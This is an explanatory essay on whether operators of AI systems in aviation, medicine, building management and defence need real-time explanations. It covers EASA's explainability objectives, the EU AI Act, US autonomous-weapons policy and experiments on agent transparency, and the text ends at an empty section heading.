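# Real-time explanations for operators of AI systems: what operators need to understand, and whether after-the-fact explanations can be relied on

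## What operational AI is and what counts as explaining it

Operational AI is artificial intelligence whose output feeds decisions in live work, such as directing aircraft, treating patients, guarding a computer network or running a chemical plant. The operator is the trained person who acts on or supervises that output and is accountable for the result. Some systems only advise, and the operator makes every decision and takes every action. Others can select and carry out actions while the operator watches and can overrule them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classes these two kinds as Level 1 and Level 2, and reserves Level 3 for systems with full authority. Unlike users of research software, operators often have to act before they have time to investigate a puzzling output, and people disagree about what they need to understand at that moment.

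Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, asked eight licensed air traffic controllers ("ATCOs") from four countries to consider a situation in which a controller is handling a busy sector, a block of airspace, at peak traffic. An AI system detects that two aircraft are on course to come too close together and proposes on screen that the controller turn one and change the altitude of the other. The interviewers asked whether the controllers would want an explanation for each of eleven purposes. They set no time limit, but a controller could realistically have under a minute to accept or reject the advisory. This is true even when the conflict is several minutes off, because the controller has other aircraft to talk to and still has to speak the instruction and hear the pilot read it back.

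The controllers did not always want an explanation. When the advisory matched their own plan, all eight would accept it and seven wanted no explanation. When they disagreed with it, half wanted one. Demand was highest for writing a report afterwards (all eight) and for justifying the decision to a supervisor (seven). Yet the controllers tended to rank those two purposes as the least important of the eleven, and checking that the advisory was safe as the most important, though with eight people the differences in ranking were not statistically significant. All of this is what the controllers said they wanted in video interviews about imagined traffic.

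### How much time operators have

Collision avoidance leaves the least time. Airliners carry equipment that tracks nearby aircraft and, if one comes too close, instructs the pilots to climb or descend. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), this instruction, called a resolution advisory, comes 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be at their closest. A milder warning, the traffic advisory, comes 20 to 48 seconds before. Pilots must not manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory; it helps them spot the other aircraft and prepare. The ACAS II Bulletin (2016), a safety publication about this equipment, gives the same timings, and the pilot action it lists for a resolution advisory is to follow it. The equipment uses conventional programming, not machine learning, but pilots would have no more time if a neural network replaced it.

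Air traffic advisories usually come earlier. One controller interviewed by Fennedy and colleagues wanted any explanation at least two to three minutes before the conflict alert, which warns that aircraft are about to lose their required spacing. A controller with under a minute to decide can't get an explanation that early.

Clinical alerts vary more in how much time they leave for a response. A warning that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, usually leaves a doctor minutes, and sometimes hours, to examine the patient and order tests. But the doctor also has other patients and alerts to deal with, so the time they can spend on this one may be far shorter.

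Planning is a borderline case of live work. Someone drawing up next month's control-room shifts, or choosing which aircraft to inspect for corrosion, has days to read several pages of explanation, change an input and rerun the model, or call the developer. So a finding that an explanation helps planners is hardly evidence that it would help in a cockpit.

### Seeing what the system is doing, and knowing why

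*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee report from the US National Academies, separates two things that people often treat as the same. The first, display transparency, gives the operator a real-time understanding of what the AI is doing. On the controller's screen, it might consist of the two projected tracks, the gap between them at the closest point, the system's next planned step and the uncertainty of its prediction. This information supports situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next.

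The committee uses "explainability" to mean information about the logic or factors behind a recommendation that has already been made. For example, a controller who believes that a turn alone would solve the conflict wants to know why the advisory also includes an altitude change. The answer would be a contrastive explanation, since it compares the advisory with the alternative the controller had in mind. Explanations can also improve an operator's mental model, which is their lasting understanding of how a system works and where it fails. The committee expected this to be the main use of explanations in fast work, where reading one would mostly help with later decisions.

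The vocabulary is not settled. Fennedy and colleagues use "transparency" to mean revealing a system's algorithm and parameters, so a tool could be transparent in their sense and still leave the controller no better informed. As an example of explanation without transparency, they give a message that two flight paths will converge at 30,000 feet in five minutes. The committee would probably classify that message as display transparency, because it reports a forecast and gives no reason for any advice. Disputes over whether controllers "need explanations" are sometimes about which of these things count as explanations.

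An interpretable model is simple or structured enough for a person to follow its actual computation. Suppose the advisory came from a short list of rules, one of which turns the slower aircraft whenever two tracks would pass within a set distance. That rule is itself the explanation, because it states what the system did. Interpretable models are not always quick to read, however. A person could follow a list of eighty such rules given time at a desk, but might not make sense of it in under a minute.

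Suppose instead that the advisory came from a neural network, whose calculations nobody can follow by reading them. A second program might vary the network's inputs, watch how the output changed, and report that closing speed mattered most. That report is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate step produces it after the model's output, without changing the model. A post-hoc explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution is called a feature attribution. A language model's account of why it gave its previous answer is also post-hoc. These explanations all come after the model's output, but the controller may well read them before deciding what to do.

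### Convincing explanations and correct ones

When a separate step produces the explanation, the explanation can differ from the computation. For example, a line of text beside the advisory might read, "The turn keeps the first aircraft clear of climbing traffic to the north." The controller looks north, finds the climbing aircraft, and accepts the advisory. But the network gave that traffic almost no weight. It had learned from years of recordings in which flights on this route nearly always turned left to avoid a military training area to the right, which has since closed.

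This explanation is plausible, meaning that it convinces the person who reads it, but it is not faithful, meaning that it does not match what actually produced the output. The fault is hard to catch because what the explanation says about the sky is true. The controller has checked that fact and found it correct, and the turn may be safe. But the controller has learned something false about the system, which will matter when the danger is on the left and the network still favours a left turn. An explanation can also be faithful but useless, as a printout of every multiplication in the network would be to anyone in a control room.

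Plausibility matters because it affects how much operators trust the system. The National Academies committee cited studies in which explanations led people to rely too much on automation, even when the explanations gave them no meaningful new information. It also noted that an explanation in the operators' professional jargon can earn trust regardless of its content, much as someone who talks like a pilot gets some of the trust given to pilots.

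An operator relies on the system by acting on its output, as the controller does by taking the advisory and issuing the turn. Reliance is appropriate if the operator follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is overreliance. With the climbing traffic, the controller's reliance turned out to be appropriate, but partly by luck, because the reason on the screen had little to do with how the network reached its advice.

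Acceptance is the decision to use a system in live work at all, which is a larger decision than accepting one advisory. The operator, the employer and the regulator can each make or refuse it. Acceptance and trust need not go together. A control centre can install a tool that its controllers ignore, and a controller can follow a tool out of duty while distrusting it. Explanations may not repair distrust. Fennedy and colleagues asked eight controllers about a new system that the controllers doubted. Five saw no need for an explanation, and one of the five said that a person who distrusts the AI will be sceptical of its explanations too.

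### What the regulator asks for

EASA's March 2024 guidance defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI application produces its results, with an appropriate level of detail and "appropriate timing". EASA (2026) has since released a proposed new issue for comment, which would extend the guidance to more AI techniques and to systems that work with a remote human or no human.

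The 2024 guidance also divides explainability by audience. Operational explainability is for people who use the system while they work, such as flight crews and controllers. Development explainability is for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who want far more detail about how the system works internally and have far longer to study it.

"Reliable" and "appropriate timing" are separate demands. The message about climbing traffic reached the controller in time but was not reliable. A faithful analysis that took four minutes to compute would be reliable, but it would appear after the two aircraft had passed each other. EASA has separate objectives for the timing of an explanation and for its validity. Although explainability is one of its basic requirements, EASA does not expect an explanation with every output, and it accepts that an operator in a time-critical situation neither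 needs a real-time explanation nor benefits from one. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for a level of explanation that fits the safety and operational context, and warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little.

### From rule traces to deep learning

For almost as long as AI has existed, researchers have wanted it to give reasons. The classic early case is MYCIN, a program from Stanford University in the 1970s that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It was an expert system, which means it applied rules that its makers had drawn from human specialists. When MYCIN asked for a test result, the doctor could type "why" to see the rule it was trying to apply. The doctor could also type "how" to see the rules behind a conclusion.

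Such a trace was almost guaranteed to be faithful, since it showed the rules the program had run, but faithfulness alone was not enough to satisfy people. The National Academies committee credits these traces with improving trust and insight but adds, following the explanation researcher Tim Miller, that they rested on a narrow idea of what makes a good explanation for people. At worst, they became what another group of researchers called soliloquies, which laid out the whole chain of reasoning for someone who had asked about one step.

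With deep learning, systems stopped providing an explanation automatically. A deep neural network learns millions or billions of numerical weights from data instead of following rules written by engineers. A computer can still log every step, but a person can no longer read that log as a line of reasoning. The committee thought that a deep, causal explanation of such systems might not be possible, and that the practical question might become when to use an unexplainable model.

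The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, took up the problem in its Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. DARPA wanted models that users could understand, trust to the right degree and manage, without a loss of accuracy. Some teams altered deep networks to learn features a person could name, and others built models with a readable structure from the start. A third group left the finished model as it was and inferred a simpler account of it from its behaviour, without looking inside. The programme also funded psychologists to study what makes an explanation work for the person who receives it.

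Aviation soon had its own projects, including the EU-funded TAPAS. According to the European Commission, TAPAS aimed to find out which features would make controllers and their employers more willing to accept AI, and its team built and tested two explainable prototypes, one for managing traffic flow and one for resolving conflicts between aircraft. Fennedy and colleagues point out that these two tasks differ greatly in how much time they allow.

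### Four views

Many regulators and researchers hold that operators cannot properly accept AI, or take responsibility for its results, unless the system provides explanations. Others, especially specialists in how people work with machines, say that during live work operators need to see what the system is doing and will do next, and that explanations of why can mostly wait until later. Developers of post-hoc methods maintain that a separate program can explain even an opaque model well enough to be useful, without any loss of the model's accuracy. Their critics would replace such explanations with models that people can read, or with thorough performance testing.

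## The view that operators need explanations before they can accept AI

The case for explanations starts with operators' responsibility for what happens. If an air traffic controller turns an aircraft on an AI system's advice and the turn brings it too close to another, investigators will ask the controller why. The controller's job was to decide whether to follow the recommendation, so "the system recommended it" is a poor answer. The full argument has four premises, each of which can be tested.

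| Premise | Later section that tests it |
|---|---|
| An operator who answers for the outcome must be able to judge each output. | Have operators accepted AI that does not explain itself? |
| Judging an output requires knowing why the system gave it. | The view that operators need to see what the system is doing and will do next |
| The explanation supplied is true of the system. | Do computed explanations describe the model correctly? Do language models report their own reasons correctly? |
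| The operator can use the explanation in the time available. | Do explanations help operators decide better in the time they have? |

Operators most need to know the reason for a system's advice when they disagree with it. A controller who had already chosen the turn that the system recommends learns little from a reason for it. But if controllers follow the system only when its advice matches their own choice, it can't improve their decisions. It is most useful when it has detected something they missed, and on the screen those cases look just like its mistakes. A reason helps the controller tell them apart. If the system recommends the turn because of a climbing aircraft that the controller had overlooked, the controller can look for that aircraft. The controller can also refuse a turn that is based on an airspace restriction that ended last year.

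The argument can fail in different ways, with different results. If operators do need reasons, but the available explanations are false or arrive too late, adding them to the system doesn't help. Anyone who still holds that operators need reasons should then want the system kept out of that job or replaced with an interpretable model. The argument doesn't apply to systems whose operators don't need to judge every output, as when collision-avoidance equipment signals a pilot to climb.

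### Three different conclusions

People use this argument to support three claims: that operators will not use unexplained AI, that regulators will not approve it, and that nobody ought to use it. Each claim needs different evidence. If thousands of operators used unexplained AI every day without complaint, they would disprove the claim that operators will not use it, but using it could still be wrong.

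*Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (Zech, Hammes and colleagues, 2026) predicts that facility managers will disable an AI system they distrust, and so calls explainability "a prerequisite for adoption". The team works on two Austrian research projects in which AI adjusts heating, ventilation and lighting. The paper argues that the law holds facility managers answerable for keeping a building safe and comfortable, so they need to know the reasons for the AI's decisions, be able to overrule them, and account for failures to tenants or regulators. It says either an interpretable model or a meaningful post-hoc explanation would meet this need.

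This is testimony from people who have installed such systems in real buildings, and they claim no formal empirical method. They did not compare managers who received explanations with managers who did not. In the case they describe in most detail, lights flicker or temperatures swing, occupants complain, trust stays damaged after the repair, and operators often switch the AI off. An explanation might have helped, but so would preventing the faults. Buildings are also an easy setting for the argument, because they warm and cool slowly and dangerous failures are rare. A facility manager can usually read an explanation before anyone suffers irreversible harm, but a controller can't count on having that time.

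The claim about approval comes from the air traffic projects of SESAR, the European partnership for modernising air traffic management. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues in one of those projects, TAPAS, states that a lack of explainability currently limits the applicability and acceptance of highly automated systems, "especially in the certification and training phases". This is the premise of their work, and they do not measure it. CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*, an EU account of the project, gives a reason to believe the part about certification. Traditional engineering moves in linear steps towards predictable outcomes and AI does not, so national authorities find AI hard to validate for safety-critical work.

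But that difficulty is one for certifiers, who want to know how the system behaves across thousands of situations and may have months to find out. An explanation of a single turn, shown on the controller's screen, does little to help them. So even if the TAPAS team was right that a lack of explainability could hold up approval, it doesn't follow that controllers need explanations while they work.

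The team's own simulations support this. Its prototype for resolving conflicts between aircraft had no explanation component. It displayed only the conflict, the predicted closest approach and a ranked list of solutions, because the designers expected controllers to have little time for anything more. Valle and colleagues concluded from the trials that users needed trust in the system rather than explanations, and that explanations were welcome mainly during training. The project's coordinator, José Manuel Cordero, told CORDIS that trust is fundamental to adoption because controllers remain responsible for their decisions. Cordero also said that beyond some point exhaustive explanations add nothing, and users have to trust the underlying logic.

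The moral claim belongs to the literature on "meaningful human control", a phrase that came out of the debate over autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that such control requires people to understand how the system makes decisions and to be able to correct it when it threatens serious harm or drifts from its goals. Understanding comes first because, on this view, nobody can intervene effectively in a process they don't understand. Control also determines who is to blame, since a person who can show that they exercised reasonable control at the critical stage has a defence. If people give up control altogether, responsibility becomes too unclear to assign. For the riskiest work, such as robotic surgery, Liu and Xu would allow AI only as a support tool, with a human making the final decision.

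It is not entirely clear how much explanation this requires, because "how the system makes decisions" could mean the reason for a particular output or the general understanding that a surgeon gets from a training course. Liu and Xu base their account on a theory by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, in which a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They say that control in this sense can exist without constant operational control by a human. Designers and employers might therefore secure much of it in advance by limiting what a system can do and training the people who use it. Liu and Xu also acknowledge that autonomous systems already act faster than people can react. In such cases, control cannot depend on an explanation for each output to be meaningful, and anyone who insists on such explanations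 has to oppose the system.

### How EASA grades the need for explanation

EASA comes closest to turning the argument into rules, though its 2024 guidance is based on a slightly different concern. EASA expects that as AI systems take on more authority, users will lose track of the logic behind automatic decisions, which could weaken both their trust in the systems and their ability to work with them. It therefore says that a system should explain its decisions and actions. How much the system should explain depends on its place in EASA's classification, which has three levels with two grades each.

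| Level | What the system does, with EASA's example | Explanation needed during operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Improves the information a person already uses, such as a display that picks out nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing rules for interfaces |
| 1B, assistance | Supports a decision, such as choosing a diversion airport | Enough for the user to decide or act on the output |
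| 2A, cooperation | Carries out agreed tasks towards the user's goal, such as configuring an automatic approach | Enough to cooperate, balanced against the effort of taking it in |
| 2B, collaboration | Shares and adjusts strategy with the user, such as a virtual co-pilot | Enough to negotiate and argue towards a common goal, with the same balance |
| 3A, more autonomous | Works independently while a person can override it, such as several drones under one ground supervisor | An "appropriate level of explanation or information" for overriding it |
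| 3B, fully autonomous | Works with no end user, such as a fully autonomous flight | None, because nobody is there to receive it |

On this scale, the need for explanation depends on the operator's role. It begins when a person has to use the system's advice, changes as the two start to share work, and ends when there is no longer an operator. A fully autonomous flight involves the most consequential AI in the table but requires no operational explanation, although engineers and accident investigators would still want one. The wording for Level 3A, "explanation or information", is also looser than the wording for the levels before it. It seems to allow a display that clearly shows what each drone is doing without explaining why.

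### EASA's eight objectives

Objectives EXP-10 to EXP-17 set out what an applicant, the company seeking approval for a system, should do about operational explainability. The applicant should work out how much explanation each relevant output needs (EXP-10) and present the explanations in a clear and unambiguous form (EXP-11).

EXP-12, on relevance, is nearly the premise that judging requires knowing why. EASA counts an explanation as relevant if the person who receives it can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. It then suggests what such an explanation might contain:

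- the goal of the action
- the assumptions and context behind the system's training
- the system's usual way of reasoning, including the weight it gave each factor
- the features of the situation that it selected and analysed
- any trade-off between safety, operations and cost
- the sources of its data

Some of these are much harder to supply truthfully than others. A designer can state the system's goal or list its data sources without examining the model's computation. Reporting the weight given to each factor does require examining that computation, and a false account would look just as good on the screen.

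Under EXP-13, the level of detail in an explanation should suit the task, the situation, the user's expertise and their existing trust in the system. Novices may want more detail than experts, and users who distrust the system may want more than those who don't. EASA warns that a long explanation takes mental effort and that a terse one may leave the user with too little understanding. Where the level of detail is adjustable, EXP-14 lets the end user choose it. The designer could also set a default, or the system could adapt the detail to circumstances within fixed limits.

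EXP-15 requires the applicant to define when each explanation becomes available, and EXP-16 requires that users can ask for an explanation or for more detail. Some explanations can wait until after the action, but some information has to come before it. For instance, if an AI system can lower an aircraft's undercarriage, the crew should know before it does so, because lowering it changes how the aircraft performs and might startle them.

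EASA also recognises what it calls latent explainability, which operators gain through training. They learn how the system behaves, then use that knowledge during operations to work out why it has done something. This takes no room on the screen and hardly any time, so it avoids much of the problem of speed. However, the explanation is the operator's own guess. A pilot with a good mental model will usually guess correctly, but the guess is most likely to be wrong in unusual cases, where the system has detected something odd.

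EXP-17 is a single sentence about validity: for each relevant output, the applicant should ensure that the specified explanation is valid. EASA describes how an applicant might show compliance for relevance, detail and timing, sometimes at length, but not for validity. Applicants therefore get the least help with the premise on which all the rest depends, that explanations are true of the system. EASA does allow them to reuse the methods they used to make the model understandable to engineers, but whether those methods describe the model correctly is disputed.

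### EASA's qualifications

EASA calls explainability one of several contributors to trust. Others include the user's past experience with the system, the system's maturity, how predictable its decisions are, and evidence of reliability from assurance processes. Poor interaction or poor reliability can lead a user to switch the system off, much as the building engineers found. EASA adds that some explanations should reduce trust. A message that the system is malfunctioning does this, and it may be especially useful to the operator.

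EASA concedes that operators gain nothing from a real-time explanation when a situation is time-critical, which is more damaging to the argument. It does not say that a system used in such situations is unacceptable, so it can't believe that an operator must have a reason for every output before acting on it. The guidance is not entirely consistent, because EASA also writes, in the text on detail, that users in more time-critical situations will require concise explanations. Perhaps EASA means that some of these situations leave time for a short message and others leave time for none, but it doesn't give a number of seconds that would separate them.

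Besides explanations, EASA asks for simpler information. A system should monitor whether its inputs fall within the conditions for which its makers can guarantee its performance, and compute its confidence in its outputs. Under EXP-18, users' training should include procedures for responding to this monitoring. Under EXP-19, users should be warned of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them. A warning that the current weather is outside the conditions for guaranteed performance may give a pilot enough reason to ignore the system's advice, even though it does not explain that advice.

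On 10 November 2025 EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act. This was a move from guidance that companies can use early towards regulatory material. On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the guidance and took comments on it until 12 August. Proposed Issue 03 covers Level 3 and adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, the rule-based family to which MYCIN belonged. EASA did not mention any change to the explanation objectives in its announcements of the two documents.

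In its most recent summary of its approach, a paper given to Asia-Pacific authorities in September 2026, EASA leans towards usable information. It describes transparency and explainability together as the information people need to understand a system's "intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs". An operator could have all of that and still not know why the system selected a particular turn at a particular moment.

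### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems across many industries, including safety components in transport and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives as one reason for the law that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. But the Commission is concerned there with people whom a system may have treated unfairly, such as job applicants. The two articles most relevant to people operating the systems set more modest requirements.

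*Article 13* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". People can interpret an output without knowing what caused it. For example, if a system's manual states that seven in ten patients with a sepsis score of 70 go on to develop sepsis, a doctor can interpret that score and act sensibly on it without knowing why a particular patient scored so high.

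The word "explain" does appear in *Article 13*, in the list of what providers must tell deployers. The list includes, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. This seems to require providers to describe whatever explanation features the system has, not to build them.

Article 14 deals with human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* text, providers must supply the system in a form that enables the people who oversee it to do the following, as appropriate and proportionate:

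- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene or stop it safely

Explanations could help with several of these, and interpretation tools might well include feature attributions. But an operator who knows where the system fails, sees a meaningful confidence figure and has a stop button arguably meets the whole list. The Act's strictest rule on checking single outputs covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. The Commission's text forbids acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control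 and asylum. The rule does not require the system to explain the identification.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Lawmakers said the delay was partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's updated *AI Act* (2025) timeline, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Systems already on the market before the new dates will generally fall under the rules only if their designs later change significantly.

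The recitals of the same regulation also exclude from the definition of a safety component any system its maker intends solely for purposes such as user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience. Much operational AI could fit that description, including an energy optimiser in an office building. If the failure of such a system poses no danger, its operators may not benefit from Articles 13 and 14.

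The AI Act's high-risk requirements will affect pilots and controllers indirectly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must take those requirements "into account" when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components, while aviation keeps its own authorities and approval procedures. The specifications EASA proposed in November 2025 are part of this process. Whether European controllers can demand a reason for an advisory will depend far more on those specifications than on the AI Act.

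### What US policy on autonomous weapons requires

Operators who supervise weapons that can choose their own targets surely have as strong a claim to an explanation as any. The governing US policy, reissued in 2023, is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. It requires that people in the right posts can inspect and audit a weapon's technology and the data behind it, and that both be "explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023), a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, noted that this language was new, that it followed the department's ethical principles for AI, and that deep learning had arrived since the original directive of 2012.

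The technology must be explainable *by* people, so someone in the organisation must be able to account for it. The weapon does not have to provide explanations to the operator, and the "relevant personnel" could be engineers or testers far from the fighting.

The Department of Defense directive has a separate clause for operators. To help them make informed decisions about engaging targets, it requires an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by clearly indicating which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status. An operator could have all of this display transparency without learning why the software classified one vehicle as a target but not another.

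Someone who wants more could appeal to another provision, carried over from 2012, which requires a weapon's design to allow its commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment". Judgment about a target might well require reasons. But the department has never defined the appropriate level, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the new directive for not clearing up such ambiguities. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of judgment changes with the weapon's operating environment.

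The directive's wording may change. In June 2026, the president ordered the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, and in late July Just Security described that update as pending. Just Security's own proposals for the new text concern how the Pentagon defines types of weapon and groups of targets, and would leave the clauses on operators' understanding unchanged.

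## The view that operators need to see what the system is doing and will do next

A controller can often judge an advisory without knowing the reason for it. Suppose the screen shows that the recommended turn will leave seven nautical miles between two aircraft, when the minimum is five, and that the new path crosses no other aircraft's path. The controller can check both claims against the radar picture, and if they are correct, it matters little how the system found the turn. For this reason, many specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, doubt that operators always need to know why a system gave an output in order to judge it.

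Their doubt is less convincing when nobody can check the output by looking at it. A doctor can't inspect a sepsis score of 70 the way an operator can inspect a flight path, so the doctor has to examine the patient, rely on the score's past record, or ask what raised it.

The National Academies committee took a position between the two. Its report states the opinion that people making fast decisions will rely mainly on display transparency, and that explanations will help them mostly later. When people have time to read, the committee expected both to affect the decision directly. It also expected AI to increase the need for both, because systems that learn can change after operators have trained on them, and training time is often short.

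### Three levels of awareness and transparency

The standard theory, by the engineer Mica Endsley, treats the three parts of situation awareness (what is there, what it means and what comes next) as successive levels. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues introduced the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which matches each level with information that a system should display about itself. An "agent" here is software that plans or acts for the operator. The last column below applies the model to the controller's advisory, with invented figures.

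| Level | What the operator grasps | What the system shows | On the controller's screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is there now | Its current state, goal and proposed action | The two aircraft, their altitudes and speeds, and the proposed turn and altitude change |
| 2 | What it means | Its reasoning, including the constraints it considered | A turn alone would leave four miles at the closest point, and the minimum is five |
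| 3 | What will happen next | The outcome it predicts and how uncertain that is | Both changes together leave seven miles, give or take one, and the first aircraft rejoins its route in six minutes |

The committee distinguishes four kinds of uncertainty, and all four could affect the advisory. The radar data may be late or missing. The system may have misread the situation, for instance by treating an aircraft that is levelling off as still climbing. Its forecast may be wrong because the wind changes or a pilot is slow to turn. And the chosen turn may not produce the spacing the controller wants. A single confidence figure doesn't show which of these is the problem, although the controller would respond differently to each. For example, asking a pilot to confirm the aircraft's altitude would settle a doubt about the climb but wouldn't help with a doubt about the wind.

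Like EASA, the committee wants operators to know when a system is near the limits of its competence, for example when thunderstorms push traffic onto routes that were rare in the training data. The committee singled this out for research because a system may be unable to detect when it is near those limits. The system would then display a confident forecast when the controller should ignore it.

Level 2 puts reasons on the live display, which complicates any attempt to keep "what" and "why" apart. But the line that mentions four miles takes only a couple of seconds to read, and it can appear with the advisory. Someone who favours display transparency can welcome a reason like that and still object to one that needs study. The remaining dispute is about how much reasoning a person can use during the work, and the experiments provide evidence on this.

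### An experiment with unmanned vehicles

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the levels cumulatively. Participants played the operator of a group of unmanned air, land and sea vehicles defending a base. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Each participant completed eight missions with only basic information about the plans, eight with the agent's reasoning added, and eight with its uncertainty added as well.

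In three of every eight missions the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as what the commander intended. A participant who always followed the agent would therefore have got three in eight wrong. The committee quotes the results:

| Information added | Change in correct use of the agent's advice | Change in correct rejection of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | +11% | +12% |
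| Uncertainty, on top of reasoning | +2% | +14% |

The 2% increase was too small to be reliable. Uncertainty information therefore helped almost entirely by getting people to refuse bad advice, which is the harder part of relying on an agent appropriately. Participants also trusted the agent more as they saw more information, and neither their workload nor their response times rose.

This experiment, usually cited in favour of display transparency, also supports showing operators the system's reasons. Adding the agent's reasoning improved both kinds of decision, probably because participants who saw what the agent had considered could also see what it had left out. However, the experiment tested how people use reasons shown on a screen, not whether an opaque model can supply true ones.

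Later work on the same model found similar benefits and some complications. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which transparency improved performance without necessarily adding workload. Trust rose with transparency but stopped rising when the interface also showed uncertainty. That may be a good result, since showing uncertainty should not always increase trust. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of an interface for managing unmanned vehicles, people performed better when the display showed uncertainty, though they seemed to find it less usable. A company that chose displays by asking operators which one they liked could easily pick one they perform worse with.

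### How far the results generalise

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched two decades of research and found 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent systems in safety-critical work. Transparency tended to help, most clearly when people responded to a system's proposals, as the controller does, or supervised it and could step in. People who only watched gained less. In one such study, seeing more of what a robotic squad member was doing hardly helped participants spot threats in the surroundings.

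Nine of the experiments measured situation awareness, and each found either an improvement or no effect. Only two found that transparency increased mental workload. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the display, and in the other, people had more text to read. People responded faster in several studies and slower in at least one.

Twelve of the 17 experiments used people such as students and local volunteers rather than operators. Only four used people with relevant expertise, and two of those studied car drivers. The benefits could be smaller for experts, because an air traffic controller may already have in mind the information that a novice needs. The drawbacks could also be larger for experts, because a controller may have a dozen other aircraft to talk to, while a student in a laboratory seldom does.

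The review's most useful evidence on experts comes from three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear control-room operators. In the first two, the displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant pump or valve, and the operators found the work less complex and responded faster to faults. Their situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, and only when spoken messages included the cause of an equipment failure as well as what had failed. In the third, one automated system started up the whole plant while operators watched its plans and progress on separate screens. These screens did not improve situation awareness, and operators detected fewer abnormal readings and checked the system less often.

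Where the information appears seems to matter a great deal. A note beside a valve adds to something the operator is already looking at, but a separate screen gives them one more thing to watch. Perhaps the operators in the third experiment also trusted a system that seemed to be reporting everything. That experiment used a different kind of automation as well as different displays, so it is hard to say which caused the worse results.

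Results from air traffic control are less encouraging. The EU-funded MAHALO project, which Fennedy and colleagues summarise, showed controllers only a recommended heading, a diagram of the possible solutions, or the diagram plus a table of what the automation was doing, when, how and why. Controllers' responses depended on how closely the advice matched their own way of working, but not on how much the display showed.

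### Moving understanding out of live work

Christopher Miller, a human-factors researcher, thinks even display transparency is too demanding for operators under heavy load, because they have no attention to spare for reviewing how an AI system is performing. The National Academies report presents his proposal alongside the committee's own. Miller proposes that operators learn beforehand how the system behaves, through training, planning and briefings, and examine afterwards what it did, in debriefings. Real-time information sometimes can't reach the operator at all, as when an enemy jams a drone's radio link.

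Human teams already work this way. A surgeon doesn't ask an anaesthetist to justify each adjustment during an emergency. They rely on shared training, and if something goes wrong, they discuss it afterwards. The idea is close to what EASA calls latent explainability, but Miller would make it the main way of understanding a system rather than a supplement.

Explanations are clearly useful in such training. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a design for a robot that patrols a store of radioactive waste. Before the robot starts work, an inspector could ask, "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?" The robot's decision-making program would try out the instruction without moving the robot, find the rule that blocks it, and report that the waypoint is too close to a storage drum. By asking many such questions, an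 inspector could learn the robot's limits without time pressure. The design depends on a program that reasons with explicit goals and rules, and uses neural networks only for narrower jobs such as recognising objects.

The committee's point about systems that learn is an objection to Miller's proposal. If the system changes in March, what operators learned in January may no longer be true, and an update can arrive with little notice. An employer could address this by freezing the system between updates and briefing operators on each new version. Situations that training never covered are harder to address. A controller who has spent weeks learning how the system behaves in ordinary traffic still needs a live warning when traffic is unusual.

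The two sides also disagree about how much information people can take in. The experiments support the committee's view, since most found no added workload, but few tested experts under the sort of pressure Miller has in mind. The committee also noted that too much information sometimes did harm, depending on the operator's personality, and it did not settle which information is worth showing live, in advance or afterwards.

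### What controllers ask for

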